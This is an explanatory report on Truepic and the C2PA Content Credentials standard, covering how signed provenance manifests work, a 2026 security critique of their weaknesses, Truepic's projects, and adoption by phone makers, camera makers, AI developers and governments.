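# Truepic's record in getting content provenance adopted

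## How Truepic and the C2PA standard work

Truepic is a San Diego company that authenticates photos and videos at the moment of capture. In February 2021 it joined five larger organisations to found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. The coalition publishes a technical standard for content provenance, which is recorded information about where a media file came from and how it has changed since. The signed records defined by the standard and the labels that show them to viewers are both called Content Credentials. The standard is separate from Truepic's products. Truepic was authenticating photos for years before the standard existed, and a phone maker or an AI developer can adopt the standard without buying anything from Truepic because C2PA licenses its specifications royalty-free.

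### The company and the coalition

Truepic's own documents give both 2015 and 2016 as the year it began. The company calls its method controlled capture. The user takes the photo inside Truepic's software, which checks the device for tampering and signs the image before anyone can edit it. Truepic sells the software mostly to businesses.

In 2018 Truepic bought Fourandsix, a maker of image forensics software, and took on Hany Farid, a computer scientist known for exposing doctored photographs, as an adviser. This gave Truepic expertise in detecting fakes, but its business remained verifying pictures as they are taken. A signature made at capture doesn't depend on how good the fakes get, whereas a detector looks for the traces left by a particular kind of fakery, which change as image generators improve. However, controlled capture can verify only pictures that people take with it, so it can't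 help with an anonymous clip already in circulation.

Microsoft's venture fund, M12, led a $26 million investment round in Truepic in 2021, the same year Microsoft and Truepic helped found C2PA. Microsoft is therefore an investor in Truepic as well as its partner.

Adobe started the Content Authenticity Initiative, C2PA's forerunner, in 2019. A timeline that C2PA (2024) presented to a web standards group runs from that launch, through a white paper involving Truepic and Farid, to the coalition's founding. C2PA announced itself on 22 February 2021 with Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic as founders. It released a draft specification that September and finished version 1.0 in December. C2PA writes the specification and the Initiative promotes its use, according to Dublin Core's *C2PA Content Credentials*, an entry in the metadata organisation's register of standards.

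### One photo, from shutter to viewer

When a reporter photographs a flooded street with a phone that supports the standard, the phone's software writes a set of statements, or "assertions", about the picture: the camera model, a thumbnail, a note that the phone created the image, and perhaps the location. Version 2.3 of the specification, dated 5 January (C2PA, 2026), describes this process.

One of these assertions holds a hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and a change to a single bit of the file gives a completely different number. There is a small complication. The provenance record normally sits inside the same JPEG as the photo, and a file can't practically contain a hash of itself, so the software skips the bytes that the record will occupy. If *B* is all the bytes of the file and *E* the skipped stretch, the assertion records

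*h* = SHA-256(*B* without *E*).

The software then hashes each assertion, lists the hashes in a structure called the claim, and signs the claim with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, which the phone embeds in the JPEG. The signature makes changes to the claim detectable, the hashes in the claim do the same for the assertions, and one of the assertions does the same for the pixels.

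A signature alone shows only that somebody's key made it. To tie the key to a product, a certificate authority issues a digital certificate, in the same X.509 format that secure websites use, and the phone includes it with the signature. Since version 2.0, released in January 2024, C2PA's own scheme has covered certificates for hardware and software only. The credential on the flood photo therefore identifies the phone or app that signed it, and the reporter's name appears only if someone adds it through a separate extension. The phone can also send a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed statement of the time. This step is optional, but without it the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires.

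Next the reporter crops the picture and brightens it in an editing program that supports the standard. The program checks the existing manifest and records the result. It then writes a second manifest with the list of edits, a reference to the first manifest, a hash of the new file and its own signature. Both manifests stay with the photo, but a viewer can test only the newer hash against the pixels, because the original pixels are gone. For the earlier stage, the viewer relies on the editing program's record that everything matched when it opened the file, as C2PA acknowledges in its explainer. The history can also be incomplete. If the reporter crops the photo in a program that doesn't support the standard and then opens it in one that does, nothing records the crop, and whoever signs next implicitly vouches for it.

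A reader opens the photo in a checking tool, which assesses the manifest against three grades defined in the specification. A manifest is "well-formed" if it follows the rules of the format. It is "valid" if, in addition, nobody has altered it since signing, the signature verifies, the certificate was in date, and the tool has not found that the issuer revoked the certificate. It is "trusted" if the certificate also traces back to an authority on the tool's trust list. The tool separately recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the recorded one.

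C2PA ran an interim trust list in its early years, then froze it on 1 January 2026 in favour of an official one. It governs the official list through its Conformance Program, which checks products and certificate authorities. The public Verify website was still using the interim list in February, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*. Users may also add their own authorities to a tool. Two tools can therefore disagree about an untouched photo simply because they hold different lists.

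If someone alters one pixel of the finished photo, the recomputed hash no longer matches and the tool returns a failure. For most JPEGs, the failure code is `assertion.dataHash.mismatch`. The code doesn't show which pixel changed or whether the change mattered. A forger who adds a body to the photo and a website that resizes it cause the same failure, as long as neither writes a new manifest.

If someone removes the manifest, the tool has nothing to test, and the result looks the same as for a photo that never had one. C2PA states in its security guidance that the design offers no protection against complete removal, but it does offer ways to recover the manifest. The signer can store a copy online and hide a watermark in the pixels that points to it, or a service can search for the copy using a fingerprint computed from the image. Because fingerprint searches also find near matches, C2PA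 (2025) recommends in a set of answers to common questions that a person review the results. Both methods work only if someone stored the copy beforehand and the viewer's tool looks for it.

The last case is harder for the standard: someone displays an AI-generated image of a flood on a good monitor and photographs the screen. The camera hashes and signs the file as it would any other, the certificate is genuine, and the check returns "trusted". This follows from the design, since none of the specification's standard status codes covers what was in front of the lens. A capture app could add its own test for screens, but that test would not be part of the C2PA check.

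### What a credential proves

A trusted credential on an intact file is good evidence that the hashed bytes haven't changed since signing, and that the signing key belonged to a product with a certificate from a listed authority. It also preserves what the signer stated about the picture, but it doesn't establish that those statements are true or that the scene was what it appears to be. According to C2PA, provenance information alone can't show that content is "true, accurate or factual". A staged photograph, or a real one with a misleading caption, can carry a trusted credential. An AI image can too, and its manifest may record that software generated it.

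A missing credential doesn't prove that media is authentic or fake. Adding credentials is voluntary, and most older devices can't do it. Many credentials are also lost through metadata stripping, which is the loss of attached information when someone uploads or re-encodes a file. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without credentials, but then warns against assuming anything based on their presence or absence alone.

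Viewers may draw the wrong conclusion from a missing label. In explaining the design of its Pixel 10 phone, Google (2025) cites research on the "implied truth effect", in which people wrongly assume that unlabelled media are free of AI when only synthetic media carry an AI label. Google therefore sorts media into those with verifiable proof of how they were made and those without. This addresses that mistake but seems to invite the opposite one, that a picture without proof is suspect. C2PA says it does not want to create two tiers of media.

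### The April 2026 security critique

In April 2026, a team from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), the US National Security Agency and the forensics firm Hacker Factor argued that C2PA doesn't work as described. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) find only two security claims in the specification. The first, claim integrity, is that a conforming checking tool can detect tampering with the credential. The second, which they call weak file integrity, is that the tool can detect changes to the file, except in an "exclusion range" of positions that the hash skips.

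They argue that any provenance system needs three further properties. The camera and the checking tool should agree on the time-stamp. Conforming tools with the same trust lists and the same version of the specification should give the same result for the same claim. A tool should also detect a change to any bit of the file, including ordinary metadata outside the manifest, a property they call strong file integrity. They conclude that the specifications and the products built on them achieve none of the five properties.

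One of the problems is the exclusion range, the part of a file that the signing software skips. Some exclusion is unavoidable because the manifest itself is stored in the file. Since version 2.2, of May 2025, the specification has also allowed the software to skip ordinary metadata, partly so that people can later delete a location for privacy without invalidating the credential. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put the GPS position in the skipped range. The researchers changed the position in a signed photo, and Proofmode Verify, a conforming tool, displayed the false location without detecting the change. The specification defines a notice for extra exclusions, but it is only informational, so the file still passes validation.

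Revocation is a more serious problem. When a key leaks or a product is found to be faulty, the certificate authority is supposed to revoke the certificate, but that helps only if checking tools look for revocations. The specification lets a tool skip the online query and record the omission with another code that is only informational. It also forbids signing software from using downloadable lists of revoked certificates because they are bulky, although Golaszewski and colleagues consider such lists better for privacy than a query about each certificate. They give the example of a Nikon Z6 III that Adam Horshack used to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid and another conforming tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

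An attacker can also strip off the time-stamp and attach another, because the authority stamps the signature after the phone has made it and nothing in the signed data refers to the stamp. An honest authority stamps only the current time, so the new stamp would usually make a photo look newer than it is, which is enough to discredit a genuine picture of an event. Some credentials also fail without an attacker. An image from a pilot by the Arizona Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, though the file hadn't changed. Federal law requires election officials to keep records for 22 months.

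The same project was milder about C2PA two months earlier. The announcement of a February talk, UMBC's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), credits C2PA with achieving its limited goal of making provenance statements tamper-evident, but calls that goal insufficient. The April paper's claim that all five goals fail rests largely on problems with revocation. If tools accept a compromised key, its holder can sign anything, and every other guarantee fails too. The Nikon case shows that this failure is real, but it depends on a compromised key. None of the paper's four worked examples shows an attacker altering pixels covered by the hash of an honestly signed photo undetected. The fairer reading is probably that the basic tamper protection works while its keys are secure, but that the arrangements for dates, withdrawn certificates and ordinary metadata are too loose for the uses the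 authors warn against, which include journalism and legal evidence.

As of late August 2026, C2PA's list of announcements contained no reply to the paper. The nearest thing is a September 2025 document in which C2PA answered earlier criticism. There, C2PA defends X.509 certificates as a practice more than 30 years old and distinguishes faults in the specification from faults in products that implement it badly. On expiry, it says a signer can add a time-stamp later if the certificate has not yet expired. It also recommends storing proof of a certificate's status in the manifest. These are reasonable answers for a careful signer, but the steps are optional, so they don't help a viewer faced with a careless or hostile one. C2PA also concedes that it had never requested an independent review of its specifications, though it knew of two public ones, by the US standards institute NIST and by the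 NSA with partner agencies.

C2PA (2026) announced version 2.3 of the specification on 9 February, emphasising support for live video and new file types and also mentioning stronger validation and tamper detection. The new version lets signing software declare which version of the specification it followed, which partly addresses the researchers' complaint that missing version numbers lead tools to give conflicting results. But the declaration is optional, and the release also added exclusion ranges to another hashing method, a move away from strong file integrity. In the full technical study behind the paper, revised in June, Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro both adopted some of their suggestions. They say that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

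## Where Truepic's own technology has been used

Truepic offers its technology in two forms. Truepic Vision lets a business request photos from someone and receive them already authenticated. Truepic's C2PA tools, which it marketed in 2024 as Enterprise C2PA, let other companies attach Content Credentials in their own products. According to Truepic's *C2PA Signing Toolkit*, this software can run on servers, in iPhone and Android apps, and inside phone and camera hardware. Most of Truepic's better-known projects use the C2PA tools, but Vision has much more documented use.

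### Phone chips

A camera app that people have to download will only ever sign a small share of the world's photos. From about 2020, Truepic worked with Qualcomm, whose Snapdragon processors run many Android phones, to build signing into the phone itself.

The first result was a prototype on the Snapdragon 865 chip. Truepic supplied firmware for the chip's Trusted Execution Environment (a protected area that ordinary apps can't reach), software connecting that firmware to Android, an online certificate authority, and a modified camera app with a "Secure" mode. In this mode, the phone sealed the date, the location and a 3D depth map into the file along with the pixels. The depth map could help expose a photograph of a screen, because a screen is flat. A Qualcomm vice president, Manvinder Singh, welcomed the work in Truepic's announcement. Truepic built the prototype on a reference design,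 a sample device that phone makers use as a starting point, so the public couldn't buy it.

In October 2023 the two companies moved on to a flagship chip, the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3. Truepic (2023) "showcased" how phones with this chip could sign both camera photos and AI-generated images. According to Qualcomm's *Trust what you see*, the project began as a proof of concept that Qualcomm proposed, and engineers from both firms worked daily to move the signing into the chip's protected area, where the keys would be harder to tamper with.

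This still didn't make the feature available to users. Axios pointed out at the time, in *The fight against deepfakes expands to hardware*, that consumers, phone makers and app developers would all have to agree to use it. Alex Katouzian, a Qualcomm senior vice president, told Axios that he expected app makers to "do the right thing" in the coming years. In 2024 Truepic was still trying to get its software into flagship phones with the chip. In the Qualcomm article, its chief executive, Jeffrey McGregor, called that "the natural next phase of the journey".

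Qualcomm advertised the feature again on a later chip, the Snapdragon 8 Elite. In the *Snapdragon 8 Elite SM8750 3 AB Product Brief*, Qualcomm said users could authenticate their photos "as real and not AI-generated via Truepic", which is more than a credential can prove.

Truepic (2025) made its largest claim on 24 September 2025, when it announced that its signing library would come "pre-embedded" in the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5. McGregor said this would bring Content Credentials to "billions of devices worldwide". Qualcomm's *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 product brief* supports the claim about the chip, listing "Truepic photo capture with C2PA-compliant certificate authority" among its features. The number of devices is much harder to believe, because the whole industry sells a little over a billion smartphones a year and the Gen 5 is a premium chip that goes into only some of them. By Truepic's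 own description, the library only enables phone makers and app developers to support credentials, so they still have to offer the feature.

The closest match among phones on sale is the Leitzphone, a £1,700 device that Leica and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi launched in February 2026. It runs on the Gen 5, according to Exibart Street's *Leica Releases Leitzphone Powered by Xiaomi*, and signs original photos to the C2PA standard. But Leica (2026) attributes the signing to "a dedicated security chip" and doesn't mention Truepic. Truepic's software could conceivably be involved, though Leica's description suggests that a separate component does the signing.

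Samsung also buys the Gen 5, as Android Authority reported, but buying the chip doesn't commit a phone maker to signing photos. When Samsung brought Content Credentials to its Galaxy S25 in early 2025, it attached them only to AI-edited images, according to PetaPixel's *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* (2025). Google's Pixel 10 phones sign every photo from their camera app, as Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, but the phones use Google's own system.

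Qualcomm has kept promoting the capability. In September 2026 its vice president Judd Heape said that Snapdragon image processors support C2PA for photos, video and audio, as Ahn Se-jun (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. Phone makers could offer this, but none appears to have announced switching on Truepic's library. One may be using the library without naming the supplier, but no phone model is documented as signing with it.

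### Ukraine and the newsrooms

Truepic and Microsoft launched Project Providence on 27 March 2023, according to Truepic's *2023 in review*. Truepic supplied the capture software, and Microsoft hosted the system on Azure, its cloud service. Teams in Ukraine used the system to photograph war damage, and the software added Content Credentials as they took each picture. Truepic counted thousands of images by the end of the year.

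The best-known results come from *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ibrahim, 2023), a written statement by Mounir Ibrahim, then a Truepic executive vice president. The Anti-Corruption Headquarters, a group that carried out work for the US aid agency USAID, used Truepic's platform to record the destruction of more than 600 cultural heritage sites. According to the group, Ukrainian prosecutors then opened at least 10 investigations using the images.

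This evidence is second-hand, since the group gave the figure to Truepic, which gave it to the Senate. Ibrahim names none of the cases. Opening an investigation is also an early step, and Ibrahim doesn't report that any court had admitted the photos or that prosecutors would have turned away ordinary ones. Even so, people were using the system in a war, for a purpose that suits it. The other side has a motive to call photographs of destroyed churches and museums fake, and a record of when and where someone took them could matter years later. This project has the most concrete reported result of all Truepic's public-interest projects.

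There is less evidence from BioBio, a Chilean news outlet. In December 2023 its journalists were using Truepic's software to take photos and videos for readers of its website, in a partnership that also included the Content Authenticity Initiative. Truepic calls BioBio the first news site to enable Content Credentials on its media. BioBio's staff helped present the work at the Initiative's symposium, so the outlet evidently took part. But Truepic's account covers only the launch and does not include the number of pictures, so it is impossible to tell whether the newsroom made a lasting change or ran a short trial.

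Outside sources better confirm Truepic's role with news publishers. C2PA's own certificates identify hardware and software, so a broadcaster that wants its name on a video needs another kind of certificate. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, keeps a list of verified publishers for this purpose. A checking tool that uses the list can verify that a signed clip came from the BBC and not from an impostor. The certificate confirms only the organisation's identity, and the IPTC does not judge editorial position.

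The IPTC says Truepic was the certificate authority for the first version of the scheme. The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada took part in the trial, and the IPTC launched the first phase at a broadcasting conference in 2024. The German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle joined later. The IPTC then added GlobalSign as a second certificate authority and began accepting any organisational certificate that complies with C2PA, which it says allowed it to add Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions, the Norwegian agency NTB and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

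Truepic therefore helped to start the scheme, but four of the eight publishers that the IPTC lists joined only once they had alternatives to Truepic. That is good for an open standard but less impressive for Truepic as a supplier. The list also shows only that these publishers can sign their work. The IPTC displays sample files from each one but gives no figure for how much of their daily output is signed.

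Truepic now seems to rely on another company for some of its certificates. It had run a certificate authority since the Snapdragon 865 prototype, but in February 2026 SSL.com's *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates* (2026) listed Truepic among the customers for certificates that meet the rules of C2PA's Conformance Program. A conforming product must use a certificate from an authority on C2PA's official trust list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative. Buying such certificates is probably easier for a small company than qualifying as an authority itself.

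### AI-generated media

During 2023 Truepic also used its tools to label synthetic media. In April it worked with the production studio Revel.ai and the author Nina Schick on *Mirror of Reflection*, a deepfake video with a credential disclosing how the studio had made it. Truepic called the video the world's first transparent deepfake. In July it signed more than 30 deepfake videos for a study by researchers at the MIT Media Lab.

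In its October project with Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, Truepic set up a free page where people could experiment with adding credentials to AI-generated images. Truepic supplied the signing software and certificates, and another company, Steg.AI, supplied a watermark. Testing the two together was sensible because a watermark can survive when an image's metadata is stripped. Hugging Face's blog published a post about the project, but Ibrahim's reference to it gives the account name "alicia-truepic", so Truepic probably wrote the post itself.

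None of this is routine commercial use. Truepic describes the Hugging Face page as a "community demonstration". The success stories it lists for its signing toolkit are these same three projects, none of which is a commercial image generator. In his Senate statement, Ibrahim also cited image generators from Adobe and Microsoft as users of Content Credentials, but he didn't say Truepic had supplied their signing software.

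### Inspections for insurers and lenders

Truepic Vision is meant to replace a visit by an inspector. When a storm damages a roof, for example, the insurer can send the policyholder a link. The policyholder opens it on a phone and follows the prompts to take photos, which Truepic authenticates and passes to the insurer. Lenders use Vision to check that a building project has reached the stage at which the next payment is due, and warranty firms use it to inspect damaged cars.

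In 2026 Truepic connected this service to XactAnalysis and Xactimate, two products from the data company Verisk that insurance adjusters use to manage claims and estimate repairs. An adjuster can request an inspection and receive the photos in XactAnalysis. Truepic says it runs more than 50 fraud checks on each submission, looking for AI-generated images, photos of screens and irregular metadata, and then seals the files cryptographically.

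Insurance avoids several of the problems that provenance faces in public. The insurer chooses the software that takes the picture, and the photo doesn't pass through a social network that could strip its metadata. The insurer can also refuse photos that don't come through that software, so a missing seal is informative, unlike a missing credential online. Truepic handles both the signing and the checking, so the insurer doesn't need a shared standard. Truepic doesn't mention C2PA in its account of the Verisk integration.

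Truepic describes the integration as live and available to every insurer on either Verisk product. It doesn't say how many have used it, and the only executive it quotes is its own president, Craig Stack. Truepic also has an agreement with Cotality, a property data company that serves mortgage lenders, and that announcement does quote the partner. In it, Cotality's Sage Nichols said the connection would cut turnaround times from days or weeks to hours (Truepic, 2026, 23 June). The subtitle said lenders "can now" order inspections through Cotality, but the text said the service would be available "later this year", so in June the partnership was confirmed but the product wasn't finished.

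Truepic has also tried to make Vision more useful as more firms join. The Risk Network, which Truepic (2025) announced one day after the Qualcomm library, lets participating companies share anonymised warnings about suspicious devices, false locations and doctored images. If someone tries to defraud one lender and then uses the same phone at another, the second lender can receive an alert. The network's value depends on how many firms take part, and Truepic named none at the launch. The supporting quotation in the announcement came from Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security who sits on Truepic's board of advisers.

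Truepic reports more than 100 million verified photos and videos and more than 300 inspection teams on its November 2026 home page, *Photo and video authentication for faster decisions*. It also says that people complete 70% of inspection requests in under ten minutes. The company doesn't state what period these figures cover or how it calculated them. But even a tenth of the reported number of photos and videos would far exceed the thousands of images from Project Providence.

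Ford provides the most specific customer result. Chris Reames, a cost control manager at Ford's vehicle protection business, says on the same page that Truepic Vision cut on-site inspections by 24%, and that those inspections took 24 to 48 hours. A statement from a named manager at a large company is better evidence than an unattributed figure, but Truepic selected the testimonial, and Reames doesn't give the number of inspections or the period. His figure measures savings in time and money. The only evidence on fraud is anecdotal. Ryan Rosett, the co-chief executive of another customer, says his firm has found fraud "multiple times" and dropped the deal. Truepic doesn't report there how much fraud Vision catches or how often it wrongly flags an honest customer.

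### Retreat or source of funds

When Truepic announced the Snapdragon 865 prototype, it said it wanted "a shared sense of visual reality across the internet by 2030". In 2023 it called itself a provider of authenticity infrastructure for the internet. In September 2024 its home page, *Digital Media Authenticity*, still presented Enterprise C2PA beside Vision. By November 2026 the company used its home page to sell inspections for insurance, lending, warranties and product recalls, and didn't mention C2PA there. The projects in Ukraine, in Chile and with AI-generated media all date from 2023, which suggests that Truepic has retreated from work against public misinformation.

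However, Truepic already described Vision as its "flagship product" in the announcement of the prototype. Inspections were the core of the business before C2PA published a standard, so Truepic can't have turned to them after the public projects disappointed it. It also kept working on C2PA after its marketing changed. In September 2025 it was still on the coalition's steering committee and was supplying the library to Qualcomm, and in February 2026 SSL.com named it as a certificate customer.

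That record also fits a more favourable reading, in which revenue from inspections pays for standards work that earns little by itself. C2PA gives its specification away, and the customers Truepic names for its signing toolkit were mostly running demonstrations. But Truepic appears to publish no accounts that separate the two activities. Investors, including Microsoft's venture fund, may have paid for some of the C2PA work, which may also help sell Vision by making Truepic look authoritative.

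Truepic does seem to have retreated in one respect, as it now puts less effort into finding public uses for its technology. Qualcomm's chip could still give the technology a very large public use if phone makers turn on the feature. Truepic's 2026 integrations with Verisk and Cotality serve companies that want to check whether a customer's photo is genuine before paying out.

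## Which phone makers, AI developers and governments have adopted the standard

The largest phone makers have worked on content provenance without any visible help from Truepic. Google signs every photo from its Pixel 10 phones with its own system, Samsung labels only AI edits, and Apple has built an alternative to C2PA. Camera makers and AI developers have adopted Content Credentials unevenly. Governments have run small trials and passed laws that C2PA could help companies meet, though the laws don't mention it.

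### Samsung and Google

In June 2025, PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* called Samsung's decision to label only AI-edited images on the Galaxy S25 "extremely misguided". It argued that phone makers should start by labeling real photos, because it is easy to prove that a photo is real and unchanged but very hard to prove that one is fake. The site had just spent two weeks testing a browser extension that shows credentials on web pages. The extension was mostly useless because almost no photos published online had credentials.

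The criticism of Samsung seems right. Someone who wants to pass off a fake can use a tool that adds no label, so labelling AI edits mainly informs people about honest users' edits. But PetaPixel also argued that, in an ideal system, nobody should trust an image without a credential. That could work only if nearly every camera signed its photos and nearly every website kept the signatures. Samsung's hardware was probably not the obstacle, since the S25 uses a version of the Snapdragon 8 Elite, the chip Qualcomm advertised as able to authenticate photos through Truepic. There is no sign that Samsung used Truepic's software, even for the AI labels.

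The Pixel 10's camera app adds a credential to every JPEG photo without the user having to choose a special mode. Google Photos adds one to any image edited with AI, and to images edited without AI if they already had one. Lynch and Hanna explain that the phone creates and stores its signing keys in a separate security chip, the Titan M2. Before Google's certificate authority issues a certificate, it verifies that the request comes from a genuine phone running a genuine copy of the app, and checks how recently the phone received security updates. Google supplies the phone, the app and the certificates, which leaves no obvious role for Truepic.

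Google also had to protect photographers' privacy. If a phone signed all its photos with one key, anyone could compare the keys and link a picture posted anonymously to one posted under the photographer's real name. The Pixel uses each key and certificate for only one image, so the signatures reveal no such link. Google says its certificate authority requires no user account and keeps no log of internet addresses, although viewers have to take this claim on trust. The phone also has a secure clock, isolated from Android's, and can time-stamp photos offline as long as the phone has stayed on since the clock last synchronised.

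### Apple's Reference Image

Apple took a different approach with Reference Image, which it announced on 9 September 2026 as a feature of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Photographers have to opt in and select a "Reference mode", which works with the main camera. In its launch announcement, Apple (2026) said the feature would not be available in China at first, and that people in the EU could view reference images but not take them.

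For Apple's Reference Image feature, each camera sensor generates its own cryptographic key in the factory, and Apple certifies the public half. Sam Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, runs WITNESS, a human rights group that has worked on trustworthy capture apps for more than a decade. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), he writes that when the photographer selects Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state that prevents its own software from altering the pixels. The sensor signs the raw data before it reaches the phone's operating system, and a security chip signs details from elsewhere in the phone, such as the zoom setting. Apple calls the resulting bundle a "secure digital negative".

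Nobody can view the negative as a normal picture until its raw sensor data has been processed to fill in colours and adjust brightness. If the photographer chooses to "develop" it, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that its own staff can't read the data. The servers check the signatures, confirm that the sensor and the phone belong together, do the minimum processing and sign the result in Apple's name. Outside experts can examine the software that does this, according to a passage from Apple's paper quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). The photographer then has the ordinary photo, which they can edit freely, and a fixed reference image to compare it with.

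Apple gives a range for when a photo was taken. The phone collects a signed time token about every 15 minutes and puts the latest one in the negative, then requests another after the photo. The photo must have been taken between the times on the two tokens. If the phone is offline for a day, the range could presumably be that long.

In a white paper published on 15 September, Apple (2026) presents its approach as an alternative to C2PA. It objects that systems based on C2PA attach their metadata after capture, that a failure anywhere in the editing chain can go unnoticed, and that a credential may tie a photo to a device or a person. Apple has therefore not adopted the standard for its camera photos. It authenticates them with its own signature, and other companies' apps display them through Apple's software on iPhones, iPads and Macs. One reader of Schneier's blog thought Apple could have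 done the same with C2PA and gained compatibility with other companies' tools. Truepic had called compatibility between systems one of the "most critical pillars" of a more transparent internet.

Apple's objection to late signing applies to the Pixel. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that the security of any Pixel credential depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system. On an iPhone, an attacker who controlled the operating system still couldn't change the signed pixels unnoticed. Apple's privacy objection doesn't fit the Pixel well, because the Pixel uses one-time keys. Neither does Apple's complaint that earlier systems took the time from the phone's general operating system.

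Apple has made a different trade-off on privacy. It wants to be able to withdraw every photo from a hacked sensor, so it keeps a private record of which photos came from which sensor. The record contains no images. Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, says the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone, but Apple's paper lists as a core requirement that outside observers must not be able to tell. This protection applies only to developed images. Apple's support guide, which a reader quoted below Schneier's post, warns that sharing an undeveloped photo may reveal the phone's serial number. Another reader worried that an attacker could hack a journalist's phone to make Apple withdraw the journalist's genuine pictures.

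Signing at the sensor doesn't prevent someone from photographing an AI image on a screen. Apple runs a private fraud check on the raw data for signs that it didn't come from a real Apple sensor, but a photo of a screen does come from one. Gregory points out that the white paper doesn't specify whether the check looks for screens, as specialist capture apps have done. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same problem online.

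### Should phones sign every photo?

In a 2023 statement to a Senate forum, Truepic's Ibrahim wrote that credentials on real photos should not be the default, and that people should be able to choose a "secure mode" much as they choose portrait or video mode. Apple's design is close to what he described, while Google made credentials the default.

The main argument for making credentials optional is privacy. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2025) note that the specifications call for creators to opt in but that a product can override this. They also warn that checking systems may treat a photo as less trustworthy simply because it has no credential, which would pressure people who have good reasons not to sign.

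The Pixel's credentials identify neither the owner nor the individual phone, which weakens the privacy argument. The optional approach also requires people to plan ahead. Someone documenting a damaged church or photographing a roof for an insurer can turn on a secure mode beforehand, but a passer-by who sees an explosion will probably just open the camera. Signing by default is therefore likely to produce far more usable evidence from unplanned pictures of news events, which are often the ones people argue about.

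### Cameras and the Conformance Program

According to PetaPixel, Leica and Nikon began adding support for the standard to their cameras in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024. Women's Agenda's *Phones could soon prove photos are real* also lists Canon. In 2025, Sony released the PXW-Z300, a professional video camera with content credentials. None of these makers is known to use Truepic's technology.

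Progress was slow because many camera manufacturers were waiting for news publishers to use credentials, while the publishers were waiting for more cameras to produce them. PetaPixel's writer found the manufacturers in this "wait and see" mode after asking every camera maker why they seemed reluctant.

The Nikon Z6 III put a genuine signature on an AI image it hadn't taken, which shows the risk of going ahead with the standard. Nikon revoked the certificate, but that can also affect real photos signed with it. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, a trusted time-stamp lets a checking tool accept a photo signed while the certificate was valid, even if the certificate was revoked later. That protects honest photographers, but it could also protect a fake signed before the maker discovered the flaw.

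C2PA set up its Conformance Program partly to make such failures less likely. The program opened in June 2025 and tests whether a product creates, signs and reads manifests correctly and protects its keys. A public online directory lists the products that pass. Before the program, a company could say it supported the standard without C2PA having checked its product.

The Pixel 10 was the first device to reach Assurance Level 2, the higher of the program's two security levels, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. This level requires hardware evidence that the phone and app are genuine, and Google said in September 2025 that only Android could yet provide such evidence for a mobile app. Sherif Hanna of Google, who co-wrote the company's account of its rating, also co-chairs the task force that designed the program. The companies being assessed helped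 write the requirements, though that doesn't mean the Pixel failed to earn its rating. Products that pass can also have undiscovered flaws, and two of the faults in the April 2026 security critique involved verification tools that conformed to the requirements.

### What AI developers attach

AI developers can add credentials more easily than camera makers, because most people use image generators through the developer's own service, which can sign every picture before the user downloads it. By late 2023 Adobe was doing this with its Firefly generator, and Microsoft with Bing Image Creator, which ran on OpenAI's DALL-E model. Stability AI had announced it would do the same for images made through its paid interface. In September 2026 Gregory named OpenAI and Google among the companies using the standard. Google applies it to AI edits in Google Photos, for example. Adobe has also released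 a version of its credential tools for businesses. These companies seem to sign images themselves, without Truepic's technology.

Some developers now also add a watermark, such as Google's SynthID. 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI has adopted a Google technology, apparently SynthID, for its generated images, and Apple plans to add SynthID to most AI-edited images in a software update due by the end of 2026. Apple is not adopting C2PA for its camera.

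Ibrahim argued in 2023 that watermarks alone could not establish provenance. Only those with the decoder can read a watermark, he wrote, and if its owner publishes the decoder, bad actors can use it to remove watermarks or add false ones. Other companies' adoption of SynthID partly addresses the first problem, but the second still applies to any watermark with a public decoder.

Credentials and watermarks do little about open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. The company behind an online service decides whether to sign its output, but users of a downloaded model decide for themselves and can usually delete the code that adds a label. David Doermann, a computer scientist who formerly managed media forensics research at the US defence research agency DARPA, told Congress in 2023 that anyone could already run deepfake software on an ordinary laptop. Truepic's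 project with Hugging Face let users of open models add credentials, but this was voluntary, and anyone making a fake to deceive people would not add them.

### What Truepic asked of governments

Ibrahim testified first at Doermann's hearing, which a House subcommittee held on 8 November 2023. The transcript is the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024). Ibrahim, a former diplomat, described seeing governments at the United Nations dismiss real images from conflict zones as fake. He asked Congress to raise public awareness, said that legislation "can be powerful", and suggested that the government use Content Credentials on its own communications. In his Senate statement three weeks later, he added that social media platforms must not strip credentials, and that federal agencies could fund research into how best to display and explain them.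 He testified to another Senate subcommittee in November 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*. Hany Farid, whom Truepic had taken on as an adviser in 2018, also testified at that hearing.

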